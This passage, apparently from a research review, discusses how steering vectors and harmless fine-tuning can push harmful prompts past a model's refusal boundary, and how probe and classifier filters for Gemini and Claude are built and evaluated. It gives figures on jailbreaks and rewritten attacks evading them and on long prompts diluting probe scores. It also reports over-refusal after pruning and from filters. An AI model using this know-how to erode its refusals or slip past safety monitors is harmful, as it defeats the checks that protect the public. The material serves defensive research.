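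The choice of layers also mattered. In Llama-2-7B, applying GOAL only to the last ten layers gave 56% compliance on OR-Bench-Hard, compared with 77% for layers 12 to 22. If the late layers still clearly separated harmful from borderline prompts, training them to use that separation should have worked better. The lower compliance fits the paper's probe results, which showed weaker separation in deeper layers.

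## Can harmless fine-tuning or steering undo the separation?

Developers often change a model after safety training for reasons unrelated to safety. A company may fine-tune the model on the company's own questions and answers, or steer it by adding a vector to its hidden states while it runs. Either change can move hidden states relative to the boundary between refusing and answering. Harmful requests can then fall on the answering side, even though nobody trained the model on anything harmful.

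### How a margin disappears

Suppose a model refuses a prompt when its hidden state h gets a positive score from a linear boundary:

score(h) = w · h − b

Steering replaces h with h + αv, where v is the added vector and α is its strength. The new score is

w · (h + αv) − b = score(h) + α (w · v)

The added term is the same for every prompt. If v points partly against w, the term is negative, and prompts that were just barely on the refusal side cross the boundary. The vector needn't have anything to do with safety. Even a vector with a cosine of −0.1 to w will move a prompt across the boundary if the total shift is more than ten times the prompt's distance from it.

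Adding the same steering vector to every prompt leaves the separation intact but puts the old boundary in the wrong place. In the earlier invented example, harmful prompts average 1 and benign prompts −1 on the coordinate that separates them, with a standard deviation of 0.5 and a boundary at 0. A vector that lowers this coordinate by 1.5 raises the share of harmful prompts on the harmless side from 2% to 84%. It also lowers the benign average to −2.5, so the groups stay equally far apart, and a new boundary at −1.5 would again classify 97.7% of prompts correctly.

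Fine-tuning is less predictable because it changes both the weights that produce h and the weights that act on it, so it can move the prompts' representations, the boundary, or both.

### Steering for compliance or JSON

Xiong, He and colleagues (2026), in *Steering Externalities*, derived two steering vectors from harmless data. They intended the compliance vector to stop chat models refusing harmless requests and the JSON vector to make them answer in JSON, a standard format for structured data. In Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the compliance vector reduced refusals of harmless requests from 2% to 0%, and the JSON vector raised the share of valid JSON replies from 63% to 69%.

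The researchers then made t-SNE plots of the model's hidden states at layer 30 and drew a line between harmful and harmless prompts. The compliance vector put 60.8% of the harmful prompts on the harmless side, and the JSON vector put 58.2% there. Steering also increased the rate of harmful answers to 400 HarmBench requests without any jailbreak. Compliance steering raised it from 2% to 38.5% in Llama-3-8B, and JSON steering raised it from 0% to 11.5% in Llama-2-7B.

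The percentages from the plots are weak evidence about the real boundary. t-SNE distorts the layout, so a line drawn on the plot isn't the flat boundary in the formula, and Xiong and colleagues call the line only illustrative. Crossing the line also predicts behaviour poorly. The compliance and JSON vectors moved nearly the same share of harmful prompts across it, but compliance steering cut Llama-3-8B's refusals on SorryBench from 25% to 11%, while JSON steering cut them only to 23%. A better test would train a linear probe on the original hidden states and apply it to the steered ones.

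JSON steering also doesn't fit the simple formula, because the researchers set its strength separately for each hidden state:

h′ = h + (z − h · u) u

Here u is the JSON direction, scaled to length 1, and z is a constant. Then h′ · u = z for every prompt, so harmful and benign prompts no longer differ along u. This kind of steering could destroy part of the separation instead of just shifting it. The amount destroyed depends on how much u overlaps with the directions that distinguish harmful prompts.

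Li, Fastowski and colleagues (2026) tested the dot-product explanation more directly in *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors*. They steered six chat models towards traits such as sycophancy and openness, and compared each vector's cosine to the refusal direction with its effect on jailbreak success. Jailbreaks succeeded more often when the vector pointed against the refusal direction and less often when it pointed along it. In the attack setting with the clearest results, the cosine explained at least 85% of the variance in five models, but only 2% in the smallest, Qwen2.5-3B. Removing each vector's component along the refusal direction consistently weakened its effect on safety.

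These results suggest that steering can suppress refusal without making the model represent a harmful request as harmless. The layer-30 plots can't show whether steering changed that representation or only suppressed refusal, because layers that late also reflect the refusal decision.

The damage also depends on how developers build the vector. When Xiong and colleagues included harmful prompts paired with refusals in the data for the compliance vector, Llama-3-8B answered 5% of HarmBench requests harmfully, compared with 36% for the original vector in the same test. Under an automated jailbreak, the rate was 76% with the modified vector, 93% with the original and 73% without steering.

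### Fine-tuning on harmless recordings

Roh, Shejwalkar and Houmansadr (2026), in *Benign Fine-Tuning Breaks Safety Alignment in Audio LLMs*, studied language models that accept spoken questions. In these models, an audio encoder turns a recording into vectors for a language model. The researchers froze the encoder and fine-tuned only the language model, so any loss of safety had to come from how the language model responded to the encoder's vectors.

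They fine-tuned on SD-QA, a set of 6,083 spoken factual questions. For each benign recording x, they found the distance to the nearest harmful recording y:

d(x) = minimum over y of [1 − cos(x, y)]

They then trained each model on the quarter of the recordings with the smallest distances. The idea comes from a study of text models, *What is in Your Safe Data?* (He, Xia and Henderson, 2024). In that study, fine-tuning Llama-2-7B on the 100 harmless examples most similar to harmful ones raised harmful compliance to 71%, compared with 13% for randomly chosen examples.

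The table shows the share of 520 spoken AdvBench requests that each model answered harmfully. The researchers measured distance with each model's own encoder and with three others. Sentence-BERT compares the transcripts, WavLM mainly captures voice and sound, and Whisper captures both words and sound.

| Fine-tuning data | Kimi-Audio | Audio Flamingo 3 | Qwen2.5-Omni |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.6% | 7.7% | 0.2% |
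| Random quarter | 5.4% | 13.9% | 5.2% |
| Closest quarter, own encoder | 58.1% | 14.8% | 30.1% |
| Closest quarter, Sentence-BERT | 87.1% | 20.2% | 9.4% |
| Closest quarter, WavLM | 34.6% | 2.9% | 23.5% |
| Closest quarter, Whisper | 33.1% | 21.4% | 30.1% |
| Farthest quarter, Sentence-BERT | 3.3% | 3.3% | 5.2% |

Closeness to harmful recordings made a large difference in Kimi-Audio and Qwen2.5-Omni. In Audio Flamingo 3, the recordings its own encoder placed closest to harmful ones did little more damage than randomly chosen recordings, and those closest in sound made the model safer. No single encoder identified the most damaging data for all three models.

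A person checking the data would probably not notice anything wrong. One of the closest recordings is a question about when the polio vaccine was developed, and its nearest harmful neighbour is a question about how to hack into a corporate network. The two were 0.015 apart, but distances for the whole set ranged only from 0.014 to 0.038, so the ranking depended on small differences. Closeness may also partly reflect similarity to an artificial voice, because a single speech synthesiser produced all the harmful recordings.

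The effect was also unstable. With random training data, Kimi-Audio answered 5% of the requests harmfully after training on a quarter of the recordings, 3% after half and 33% after three quarters. The paper doesn't report how much results varied between training runs, so chance may explain some of these differences. Adding café noise to the training recordings closest in wording, without changing the words, cut Kimi-Audio's rate of harmful answers from 87% to 1%. On another set of 939 harmful requests, training on the closest quarter by wording raised the rate only from 14% to 26%.

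Training on the recordings whose wording was farthest from harmful prompts made Kimi-Audio and Audio Flamingo 3 safer than before, but it didn't protect Qwen2.5-Omni. A simple instruction to refuse harmful requests worked better. In one badly affected version of each model, it cut harmful compliance on AdvBench from 66% to 0% in Kimi-Audio, from 24% to 0% in Audio Flamingo 3 and from 30% to 0.6% in Qwen2.5-Omni. Roh and colleagues report no such test for the versions that complied most often, such as the Kimi-Audio version at 87%. The drop suggests that the boundary had moved and that an instruction could move it back. But they don't report how many harmless requests the models refused with that instruction, so it may have made them refuse more of those too.

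### Whether the models still recognised harm

Roh and colleagues conclude that the fine-tuned models still detected harmful content but stopped refusing it. Their evidence on refusal is fairly direct for Audio Flamingo 3. At layer 26, the average position of harmful requests along the refusal direction fell from about 186 to 34 after training on the closest quarter of examples by wording, and to 8 after training on the closest three quarters. Harmful compliance rose to 20% and 32%, respectively. The evidence for Qwen2.5-Omni is weaker because the researchers calculated its refusal direction by comparing 519 refused requests with the only one it had answered. The direction may therefore partly reflect peculiarities of that request.

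The researchers' evidence that the models could still recognize harmful recordings after fine-tuning is mainly that the encoder was frozen. But t-SNE plots of Whisper's vectors showed harmful and benign recordings heavily mixed, so the models may distinguish them mostly in the language model, whose weights did change. The researchers didn't measure the harmfulness signal there.

They also argue that fine-tuning text models, by contrast, overwrites both detection and refusal. In *DataShield*, however, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found that fine-tuning Llama-3-8B-Instruct on harmless data moved harmful prompts much further along a compliance direction but only slightly towards the harmless side of a harmfulness direction. PCA plots still showed harmful and benign prompts in separate groups. This fits the stable harmfulness signal that Zhao, Huang and colleagues reported after fine-tuning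 models to accept harmful requests. Like Zhu and colleagues' harmfulness probe, the plots don't show whether finer distinctions survived.

### Separate weights for producing harmful answers

In *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026) estimated how much each of a model's weights contributed to harmful and to ordinary answers, then set to zero the weights that mattered mainly for harmful ones. This pruning removed about 0.0005% to 0.001% of the weights, or 40,000 to 80,000 in a model with eight billion. Harmful output under jailbreaks fell sharply, while most general abilities changed little.

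Different types of harm shared many of these weights. For example, pruning those identified from malware requests also reduced hate speech. The weights for harmful answers had almost no overlap with those for answering trivia questions, partly because the method had already excluded weights important for ordinary instructions. A control experiment gives better evidence. Pruning the weights for trivia knowledge weakened harmful answers roughly in proportion, but pruning the weights for harmful answers left trivia knowledge mostly intact.

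The table shows how far pruning could reduce harmful output while lowering trivia accuracy by at most five percentage points. All results are for prefilling, a family of jailbreaks. For the last column, the researchers also disabled refusal to check whether pruning did more than make the models refuse.

| Model | Reduction in harmful output | Reduction with refusal disabled |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, base | 47.5% | Not tested |
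| Llama-3.1-8B, chat | 92.2% | 82.3% |
| OLMo-3-7B, base | 37.1% | Not tested |
| OLMo-3-7B, after training on example answers | 82.4% | 38.5% |
| OLMo-3-7B, after preference training | 98.0% | 83.1% |
| Mistral-7B, chat, no explicit safety training | 65.5% | 12.2% |

The weights for harmful answers became easier to separate from those for trivia as alignment training progressed. In OLMo-3, much of the early gain depended on refusal, but this changed after preference training, in which a model learns to favour the better of two replies. The pattern is much weaker in Qwen2.5-14B, where pruning removed 93.5% of harmful output from the base model and 96.3% from the chat model. Orgad and colleagues suggest that this base model had already received some alignment training, because it often refused. They acknowledge that they can't separate the effect of alignment training from that of more training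 in general.

Pruning gave some protection against the harmful output that can follow harmless fine-tuning. After training on harmless instructions from the Dolly dataset, the original Llama-3.1-8B had a harmfulness score of 0.30 on a scale from 0 to 1, while the pruned version scored 0.04. The protection was much weaker in Qwen2.5-32B, where the scores were 0.22 and 0.15. Fine-tuning on harmful examples largely restored harmful output, so pruning had left much of the underlying knowledge in place.

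The weights a model uses to write harmful answers can be separable even when harmful and benign prompts overlap, because reading a request and writing an answer can depend on different weights. Suppose a hidden state has two coordinates. At the end of both a jailbreak and a borderline question, the first is 0.4 and the second is 0. The second rises to 1 only when the model starts writing a harmful answer. No classifier could distinguish the two prompts from these coordinates before the reply begins. But setting the weight that acts on the second coordinate to zero would disrupt the harmful answer and leave the borderline one unchanged.

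The pruned models behaved broadly this way. They could still identify harmful requests and explain the danger, although they sometimes refused to do so unless the researchers started the reply for them. The weights identified for producing, refusing, detecting and explaining harm were also largely distinct, with any two sets sharing less than 3.3% of their combined weights.

The separation was less clean for harmless requests on sensitive topics. After pruning, Llama-3.1-8B refused 70% of harmless questions about financial advice, up from 2%. The two Qwen models still answered most of these questions, but often apologised first. Some of the pruned weights may normally suppress refusal, so removing them can cause over-refusal as well as reduce harmful output.

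## What overlap does to safety classifiers

Refusal training leaves gaps, so many developers also run a safety classifier as a separate check. The classifier has to find a few harmful prompts among many benign ones. Suppose 100 of a million prompts are harmful, and the classifier catches 90% of them with a 1% false-positive rate. It flags 90 harmful prompts and 9,999 benign ones, so fewer than 1 in 100 flagged prompts is harmful.

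If π is the share of prompts that are harmful, d the detection rate and f the false-positive rate, the share of alarms that are correct is

πd / [πd + (1 − π)f]

In the example, one prompt in 10,000 is harmful (π = 0.0001). Catching every harmful prompt instead of 90% of them would add only ten correct alarms. For half the alarms to be correct at 90% detection, the false-positive rate f would have to fall to about 0.009%, or one false alarm for every 11,000 benign prompts.

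At rates this low, a small region of overlap can produce most of the errors. Suppose 1% of benign prompts are borderline, and the classifier flags 15% of those but only 0.01% of the rest. Out of a million benign prompts, it would flag 1,500 borderline ones and 99 others. Perfectly separating the non-borderline prompts from harmful ones would remove only those 99 false alarms.

### Google's probes for Gemini

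Cybersecurity prompts are hard to filter because people who defend networks ask many of the same questions as people who attack them. Prompts from both groups also resemble those from programmers, who send far more prompts than either group. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) trained probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks, using hidden states from a middle layer of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash.

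The training data included hard negatives that security experts selected and labelled, such as a question about how the 2017 breach of the credit agency Equifax worked or a request to check code for weaknesses. The researchers also generated conversations that develop like a gradual attack but never become malicious. They don't report results for a probe trained without hard negatives, so it's unclear how much these examples helped. In Kale and Vishwanath's experiment on prompt injection, adding hard negatives sharply reduced false alarms.

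Like Fomin's leave-one-dataset-out test, the evaluation used data that differed from the training data. The everyday prompts for training and testing came from different Google products. The researchers set the thresholds on everyday prompts unrelated to programming, then tested those thresholds on programming prompts. The training data contained no jailbreaks and, for most of the probes, no very long prompts.

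Each threshold minimised a weighted error, in which flagging an everyday prompt counted ten times as much as missing an attack and 25 times as much as flagging a hard negative. Everyday prompts have the most weight because they vastly outnumber the rest. This weighting also allows more errors where attacks and benign requests are most alike.

With these weights, the researchers' preferred probe flagged 6.7% of short hard negatives and missed 8.6% of short attacks. With an earlier set of weights, in which a missed attack counted a fifth as much, it flagged 2.0% and missed 16.7%. Gupta and Tanwisuth used d′ to tell a better classifier from a moved boundary. It is about 2.9 with these weights and 3.0 with the earlier ones, so changing the weights mostly moved the boundary.

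If the scores are normally distributed with equal spread, a d′ of 2.9 corresponds to an AUC of 0.98. By academic standards, that separates attacks well from their benign look-alikes, but they still overlap enough to cause problems in a filter. The estimate is rough because, judging by the reported percentages, the test set seems to have only 149 short hard negatives, so a single false alarm changes the false-alarm rate by 0.7 points.

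### Short attacks in long prompts

A programmer may paste a whole codebase into a prompt. The long test prompts averaged more than 900,000 tokens, and the harmful ones contained only a short harmful request. The simplest probe scores every token and averages the results:

score = (1/n) Σ w · x(j)

Here x(j) is the hidden state of token j, and n is the number of tokens. Suppose 20 harmful tokens score 5 each, all others score −1, and the probe flags any prompt with an average above 0. In a prompt of 100 tokens, the average is 0.2, so the probe flags it. In a prompt of 900,000 tokens, the average is almost exactly −1, so the probe doesn't flag it, even though the harmful tokens have the same scores.

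An attention probe replaces the plain average with a weighted one, with weights calculated from the hidden states. If each harmful token has 3,000 times the weight of any other token, the 20 harmful tokens have 99.9% of the total weight in the short prompt but only about 6% in the long prompt, where the score is again negative.

Taking a maximum avoids this dilution. Kramár and colleagues' MultiMax probe has several scoring directions, v(1) to v(H), and adds up the highest score on each:

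score = Σ over h of [maximum over j of v(h) · y(j)]

The vector y(j) is token j's hidden state after a small neural network transforms it. Adding harmless text to a prompt can't lower the maximum token score, but it can raise it by chance. If each benign token has a one-in-a-million chance of a very high score, a 100-token prompt has a 0.01% chance of containing such a token, and a 900,000-token prompt has a 59% chance. One probe, trained with attention weights but run with a maximum instead, flagged 44% of the long benign prompts.

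The preferred probe takes weighted averages over windows of ten tokens and uses the highest. This reduces the effect of a single odd token, while a harmful passage still raises the score. The table compares this probe with the two averaging methods and with Gemini 2.5 Flash itself, which the researchers instructed to classify prompts.

| Test prompts | Plain average | Attention | Windows | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
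|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Benign prompts flagged* | | | | |
| Everyday, short | 1.1% | 0.3% | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| Everyday, very long | 0.5% | 0.0% | 1.2% | 0.7% |
| Hard negatives, short | 11.4% | 10.1% | 6.7% | 14.1% |
| *Attacks missed* | | | | |
| Short | 13.7% | 10.0% | 8.6% | 8.6% |
| Very long | 99.1% | 87.9% | 3.0% | 6.1% |
| Spread over a conversation | 63.3% | 35.9% | 26.3% | 13.5% |
| Known jailbreaks | 70.5% | 2.4% | 2.4% | 8.7% |
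| Rewritten to avoid detection | 47.6% | 43.4% | 42.5% | 20.7% |

All three probes read the same layer of the same model. The attention probe missed 88% of the long attacks and the windowed probe missed 3%, so the hidden states contained enough information to detect most of the attacks the attention probe missed. A long harmful prompt's average hidden state can overlap with those of benign prompts even when the states of a few tokens clearly set it apart.

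An attention probe trained directly on long prompts also worked. It missed 1.3% of long attacks, but training it took 22 times as much compute. Better ways of combining token scores gave much of the same benefit without the extra compute.

In their main results, Kramár and colleagues report a lower overall error for both Gemini 2.5 Flash and the larger Gemini 2.5 Pro than for any probe, although they write that one of their probes outperforms all the language models they tested. The probes' advantage is that they need less computation, because they use hidden states the model has already computed.

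### Sending uncertain prompts to a larger model

A cascade uses a cheap classifier for easy prompts and an expensive one for doubtful prompts. Let s(x) be the probe's score for prompt x, with a lower threshold τ₁ and an upper threshold τ₂. The verdict is

- benign, if s(x) ≤ τ₁
- the language model's own verdict, if τ₁ < s(x) < τ₂
- harmful, if s(x) ≥ τ₂

Kramár and colleagues found the lowest error when the probe deferred about 8% of prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash, although an appendix gives the share as about 3%. A cascade of the two could also outperform Flash on its own at roughly one fiftieth of the cost. The error bars are wide, and many overlap.

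Deferring more prompts beyond the best setting made the results worse. The probe was right about some prompts that Flash got wrong. As the table shows, the probe flagged half as many hard negatives as Flash and missed fewer known jailbreaks.

The cascade saves a lot of money, but it doesn't remove the overlap. It defers the prompts near the boundary, and Flash flagged 14% of the hard negatives. In the opening example, a classifier with that rate would still produce about 1,400 false alarms on the 9,999 borderline prompts. The researchers also tried eight alternative sets of instructions for the language model, but none reduced both missed attacks and false alarms.

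A harmful prompt that scores below τ₁ never reaches the language model. This matters most when attackers adapt to the filter. In the test with rewritten attacks, the windowed probe missed 42% and Flash missed 21%. Kramár and colleagues used another model to check whether the replies were still harmful, so these misses weren't simply requests that had become harmless. They acknowledge that their methods don't significantly reduce the success of adaptive attacks.

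### Reading the reply with the prompt

The Gemini probes check only prompts. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, also checks replies in its system for guarding against requests for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The 2025 version used one classifier for prompts and another for replies. It refused 0.38% of real traffic and added 23% to computing costs.

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) tested a system of this design in *Constitutional Classifiers++* and found jailbreaks that evaded both classifiers. Some prompts looked harmless until the model began to answer, and some replies looked harmless to a classifier that had not seen the prompt.

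The researchers replaced the pair with an exchange classifier, which evaluates the reply in the context of the prompt while the model is still writing. This can help even when a jailbreak and a borderline question have the same embedding, because their replies may differ greatly. Giving a classifier more information can lower ε, the smallest error rate any classifier could achieve, but can't raise it.

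Anthropic paid outside testers, known as red-teamers, to attack each version. The table counts the high-risk jailbreaks they found. Each obtained answers to at least six of eight forbidden questions, with at least half the detail an unprotected model would give. Cost is relative to the older design.

| System | High-risk jailbreaks | Attempts | Real traffic refused | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and reply classifiers | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% | 100 |
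| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% | 150 |
| Cascade of two exchange classifiers | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% | 27.8 |
| Cascade starting with a probe | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% | 3.5 |

The exchange classifier had a lower rate of successful jailbreaks and refused less traffic than the older design. Moving the decision boundary alone can't achieve both, so reading the prompt and reply together probably improved the separation between harmful and benign exchanges.

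The red-team counts are too small to settle the comparison between the two systems, though. At the older system's rate, 226,000 attempts would yield about four high-risk jailbreaks, and chance alone would produce two or fewer about a fifth of the time. The systems also protected different Claude models.

Cunningham and colleagues compare the final system's refusal rate of 0.05% with the 0.38% reported for the 2025 version. The improvement is much smaller against their own implementation of the older design, which had a refusal rate of 0.073%. The two intermediate systems refused less often than the final one, whose clearest advantage is that it uses less compute.

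A refusal rate also differs from a false-positive rate, because some of the refused exchanges may have been harmful. At 0.05%, the filter refuses 500 exchanges in a million. If 100 of the million were harmful and the filter caught them all, a fifth of the refusals would be correct, which is far better than the one in 100 in the opening example. The other 400 refusals would still be mistakes.

### A probe that scores every token

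The final system starts with a linear probe. In the main experiments, this probe read the hidden states of Claude Sonnet 4 at every layer. For each token t, it joined these states into one long vector ψ(t) and computed

z(t) = w · ψ(t) + b

Such a probe takes very little compute. The researchers estimate that it needs 377,000 operations per token for an open model with 27 billion parameters. A separate classifier with four billion parameters needs about eight billion operations per token.

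Training is harder than the formula suggests because each label applies to a whole exchange. Suppose two replies open with the same harmless sentence and only one later turns harmful. Ordinary training pushes the classifier's estimated chance of harm during the shared sentence towards 50%, although nothing harmful has appeared yet.

The researchers dealt with this in two steps. They first averaged the scores over 16 consecutive tokens, giving z̄(t), so that one unusual token couldn't trigger a false alarm. They then weighted each position's contribution to the training loss by

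weight(t) = exp(z̄(t)) / Σ exp(z̄(j))

A position with a score of 4 has about 1,100 times the weight of one with a score of −3. Training therefore barely penalizes the probe for scoring the harmless opening as harmless, but heavily penalizes a confident false alarm in a benign exchange. Like the windowed probe for Gemini, this method responds to a short run of harmful tokens rather than to a high average over the whole text.

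Cunningham and colleagues tested the probe on about 7,000 red-team exchanges, all from red-teamers whose work was not in the classifiers' training data. They set every classifier's threshold to refuse 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of conversations with ChatGPT.

About 1.4% of the attacks succeeded against the probe. The probe did better than a very small external classifier (a separate language model trained to classify exchanges) and nearly matched a larger one based on Claude Haiku 4.5. Probes that read fewer layers did worse.

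The probe also flagged more benign scientific requests than the external classifiers did. The probe and the classifiers all refused the same share of WildChat, so the extra false alarms were on questions close to the forbidden subjects. A threshold set on general traffic can hide this kind of error.

### Combining classifiers that fail on different prompts

Averaging the scores of the probe and the Haiku-based classifier stopped more attacks than either did alone. It also worked better than averaging the scores of the two external classifiers. The researchers chose the weights for each pair on the test data, which favours the combinations slightly, but equal weights worked nearly as well when the probe was paired with the Haiku-based classifier.

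They attribute the gain to more independent errors. The probe's scores had a lower rank correlation with the Haiku-based classifier's scores than the two external classifiers' scores had with each other. Noise in one classifier could also lower the correlation, but a noisy score wouldn't have improved the average so much.

A simplified calculation shows how much independence can matter. Suppose two classifiers each have a d′ of 3, their scores are normally distributed with equal spread, and their errors within each class have a correlation of ρ. Their average has

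d′ = 3 / √[(1 + ρ) / 2]

| | d′ | Caught at 0.1% false positives |
|---|---|---|
| One classifier | 3.00 | 46% |
| Average of two, ρ = 0.9 | 3.08 | 50% |
| Average of two, ρ = 0.5 | 3.46 | 65% |

Adding a second classifier that makes nearly the same mistakes as the first gains four percentage points, while adding an equally accurate one whose mistakes are more independent gains nineteen.

A classifier that reads hidden states may still fail on the same prompts as one that reads text. In *The Entanglement Wall*, adding a hidden-state classifier's predictions to a text-based classifier didn't improve its ranking of matched pairs. Developers have to check whether two classifiers fail on different prompts in the data that matters to them.

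In Anthropic's final cascade, the probe checks every exchange and sends suspicious ones to the Haiku-based classifier. For those exchanges the final score is

z(final) = 0.55 z(probe) + 0.45 z(classifier)

Anthropic ran this system alongside real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 in December 2025. The probe passed about 5.5% of the traffic to the next stage, and the full system flagged 0.05%. A false alarm from the probe therefore uses some extra computing time but doesn't by itself block the user. In the Gemini cascade, by contrast, a high enough probe score flags a prompt on its own.

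OpenAI's 2025 systems went further in this direction, according to Cunningham and colleagues. The first stage only checked whether an exchange involved a sensitive subject such as biology, and a more compute-intensive classifier then assessed the risk. This design leaves the second stage to separate harmful from benign biology questions.

### Testing near the boundary

A test of a filter should measure false alarms on ordinary traffic and on near neighbours separately. The rate on ordinary traffic determines how many people the filter interrupts overall, while the rate on near neighbours determines whether a biologist or a security engineer can use the model. A single average would hide a serious failure on this small group because most of the prompts in it would be easy ones.

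Confirming a very low false-alarm rate also requires a large test set. If a filter raises no false alarms on n independent benign prompts, one can be 95% confident that its true rate is below about 3/n. With XSTest's 250 safe prompts, the lowest bound one can establish is therefore about 1.2%. Showing that the rate is below 0.05% takes about 6,000 benign prompts with no false alarms, and those prompts must resemble the filter's real traffic.

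AUC does not measure how well a classifier detects harmful prompts at a strict threshold. In David and Fomin's experiment, asking for an A-or-B label raised the probe's AUC on HarmBench but lowered the share of harmful prompts it caught at a 1% false-positive rate.

The training data should also include near neighbours, both harmful and benign. If all the benign examples sound professional and all the harmful ones sound crude, a classifier can learn to treat professional language as a sign that a prompt is benign. Some near neighbours in the test set should come from sources left out of training, because otherwise the test may measure how well the classifier has learned one author's style.

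### How far developers rely on filters

Developers now treat these filters as a major part of their defences. Kramár and colleagues write that training a model to refuse harmful requests is not yet robust enough. They also write that their findings informed the probes in Google's public Gemini products.

The quality of Anthropic's misuse classifiers has affected when it releases models. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, the company's chief executive, Amodei (2026), argues that the risk of misuse depends on a developer's safeguards and how it tests them. CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) quotes a passage from the essay in which he wrote that the classifiers were "not yet at the standard" that more capable models require, and that a recent pause in the general release of new frontier models would last until the classifiers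 improved.

The filters also determine which version of a model most people can use. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes the two as the same underlying model. Fable has strong biology and cybersecurity safeguards, so the company can offer it to everyone. Organisations doing beneficial work in those fields can apply for access to Mythos. This arrangement takes into account who is asking, which can help when a researcher and an attacker would send the same prompt.

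Safety classifiers have considerably inconvenienced harmless users. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (June 2026) reported that the safeguards would sometimes catch harmless requests and that they triggered in under 5% of sessions on average. That is far above the 0.05% in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, but the figures aren't directly comparable because a session can contain many requests and Fable's filters also cover cybersecurity. Fable 5 sent the affected queries to a less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8, instead of refusing them, so a false alarm disrupts the user less.

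Anthropic has since adjusted the filters in both directions. In August it cut Fable 5's biology blocks by about 85% to reduce false positives, according to Constantin (2026), *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*. It continued to block work in fields such as virology and toxicology that could be used for both good and harm. The cut could have come from a better classifier or just a looser threshold, and telling which would require detection rates from before and after the change.

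In September, Anthropic chose a wider safety margin for Fable 5.1 because the model was more capable in cybersecurity. Its *System Card* (2026) says the classifiers would still block some benign or borderline uses as a precaution, though with fewer false positives than Fable 5 had at launch. Anthropic thus accepted errors where harmful and benign prompts overlap while it worked on the classifiers.

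A classifier trained or adjusted for a known jailbreak can do very well against it without having learned to recognise harm in other forms, so its success is weak evidence that it will block the next one. *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026) reports that Fable 5 returned to the market in July with a new classifier that blocked one known jailbreak technique in over 99% of cases. That technique had prompted US export controls on the model.

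Filters can also fail for reasons unrelated to embeddings. Anthropic disclosed that its bioweapon classifiers had been off for 133 million exchanges with contractors, and Constantin also reported this in *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026). Cunningham and colleagues had warned of such problems after finding that faults in the surrounding software could work as jailbreaks, no matter how good the classifier was.

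In November, Anthropic opened a public test of a tool for business customers that detects misuse spread across many requests (Kovacs, 2026, *Anthropic Expands Enterprise Safeguards for Detecting AI Misuse*). Each request in such a series may look benign by itself, so a filter that judges them one at a time could miss the pattern even if it classified every prompt correctly.

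## Could any prompt filter be complete?

A complete prompt filter would block every harmful prompt and pass every benign one. Real filters fall short for three reasons. A filter may represent harmful and benign prompts with similar vectors even though their texts differ. It may have too little computing power to work out what a prompt asks the model to do. Or the text may lack the information that decides whether an answer would cause harm. Better training can improve the representation, and more computing power can help the filter interpret the prompt, but neither supplies missing information.

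### When the same words come from different people

Suppose 1,000 people send an assistant exactly the same question, and 20 of them plan to use the answer to hurt someone. A filter that reads only the question has to treat all 1,000 alike. If it passes the question, it makes 20 errors, and if it blocks the question, it makes 980. Deciding at random doesn't help. If the filter blocks the question with probability q, the expected number of errors is

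980q + 20(1 − q) = 20 + 960q

which is lowest at q = 0. On average, the random filter also blocks the same share of harmful senders as of harmless ones, so it can't tell them apart at all.

The same argument works for any mix of senders. Let h(x) be the share of people sending text x who intend harm. A filter that blocks x with probability q has an error rate on that text of

q[1 − h(x)] + (1 − q)h(x) ≥ min[h(x), 1 − h(x)]

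The left side is a weighted average of the two shares, so it can't be lower than the smaller one. *Probe Before You Preach* (2026), a study of diagnosing pupils' misconceptions in algebra, proves more generally that with any number of classes, the error on a given input is at least 1 minus the share of the most common class.

If P(x) is the share of all prompts that have text x, the lowest error rate that any text-only filter can reach is

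E = Σ P(x) min[h(x), 1 − h(x)]

Statisticians call this the Bayes error, and *Thermodynamics of classifiers* (2026) gives an equivalent formula for two classes. The lowest error rate ε defined earlier is the same kind of minimum for hidden states.

No rule based on an embedding of the text can beat E. Identical texts get identical vectors, so any rule that uses the vector depends only on the text. A larger encoder, a different layer or a curved boundary doesn't change this.

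A filter that uses embeddings can do worse than E, however, if the encoder gives different texts the same vector. Suppose another 100 people send a second question, and 60 of them intend harm. A filter that reads the texts can pass the first question and block the second, which makes 20 + 40 = 60 errors. If an encoder gives both questions the same vector, the best the filter can do is pass both, which makes 20 + 60 = 80 errors. A better encoder could remove the extra 20 errors but not the other 60.

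### Requests where intent decides

How much this bound matters depends on what "harmful" means. Most of the datasets discussed so far label the text itself, so identical prompts always get the same label and the bound is zero. It can be above zero only when harm depends on what the sender does with the answer.

Dual-use requests, which ask for something with both legitimate and harmful uses, are the main example of prompts whose intent a filter can't determine from the text alone. *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (Wybitul, 2025) cites the question of which features of viral surface proteins human antibodies recognise. A vaccine researcher and someone who wants to modify a virus to escape the immune system could ask this in the same words. *LLMs are Vulnerable to Malicious Requests with Indistinguishable Intent* (2026) also notes that identical text can't reveal differences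 in hidden intent, but adds that a safe and useful reply may still be possible.

A developer will make errors whether it blocks or answers such a question, but it can choose which errors to make. Suppose one harmful answer is as bad as C wrongful refusals. For the 1,000 senders, blocking the question causes 980 wrongful refusals, while answering it gives 20 harmful answers, which are as bad as 20C wrongful refusals. Blocking is therefore better once C exceeds 49.

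*Claude's Constitution* (2026), Anthropic's account of how its models should behave, uses a similar thought experiment. It suggests that Claude imagine 1,000 different users sending the same message and choose a reply as a policy for all of them. If the message asks which household chemicals produce a dangerous gas when mixed, answering is probably fine, because most of the users are probably curious or concerned about safety and the information is easy to find. For some other tasks, the document says Claude should refuse even if only one user in a million could cause harm, a policy that treats one harmful answer as worse than 999,999 wrongful refusals.

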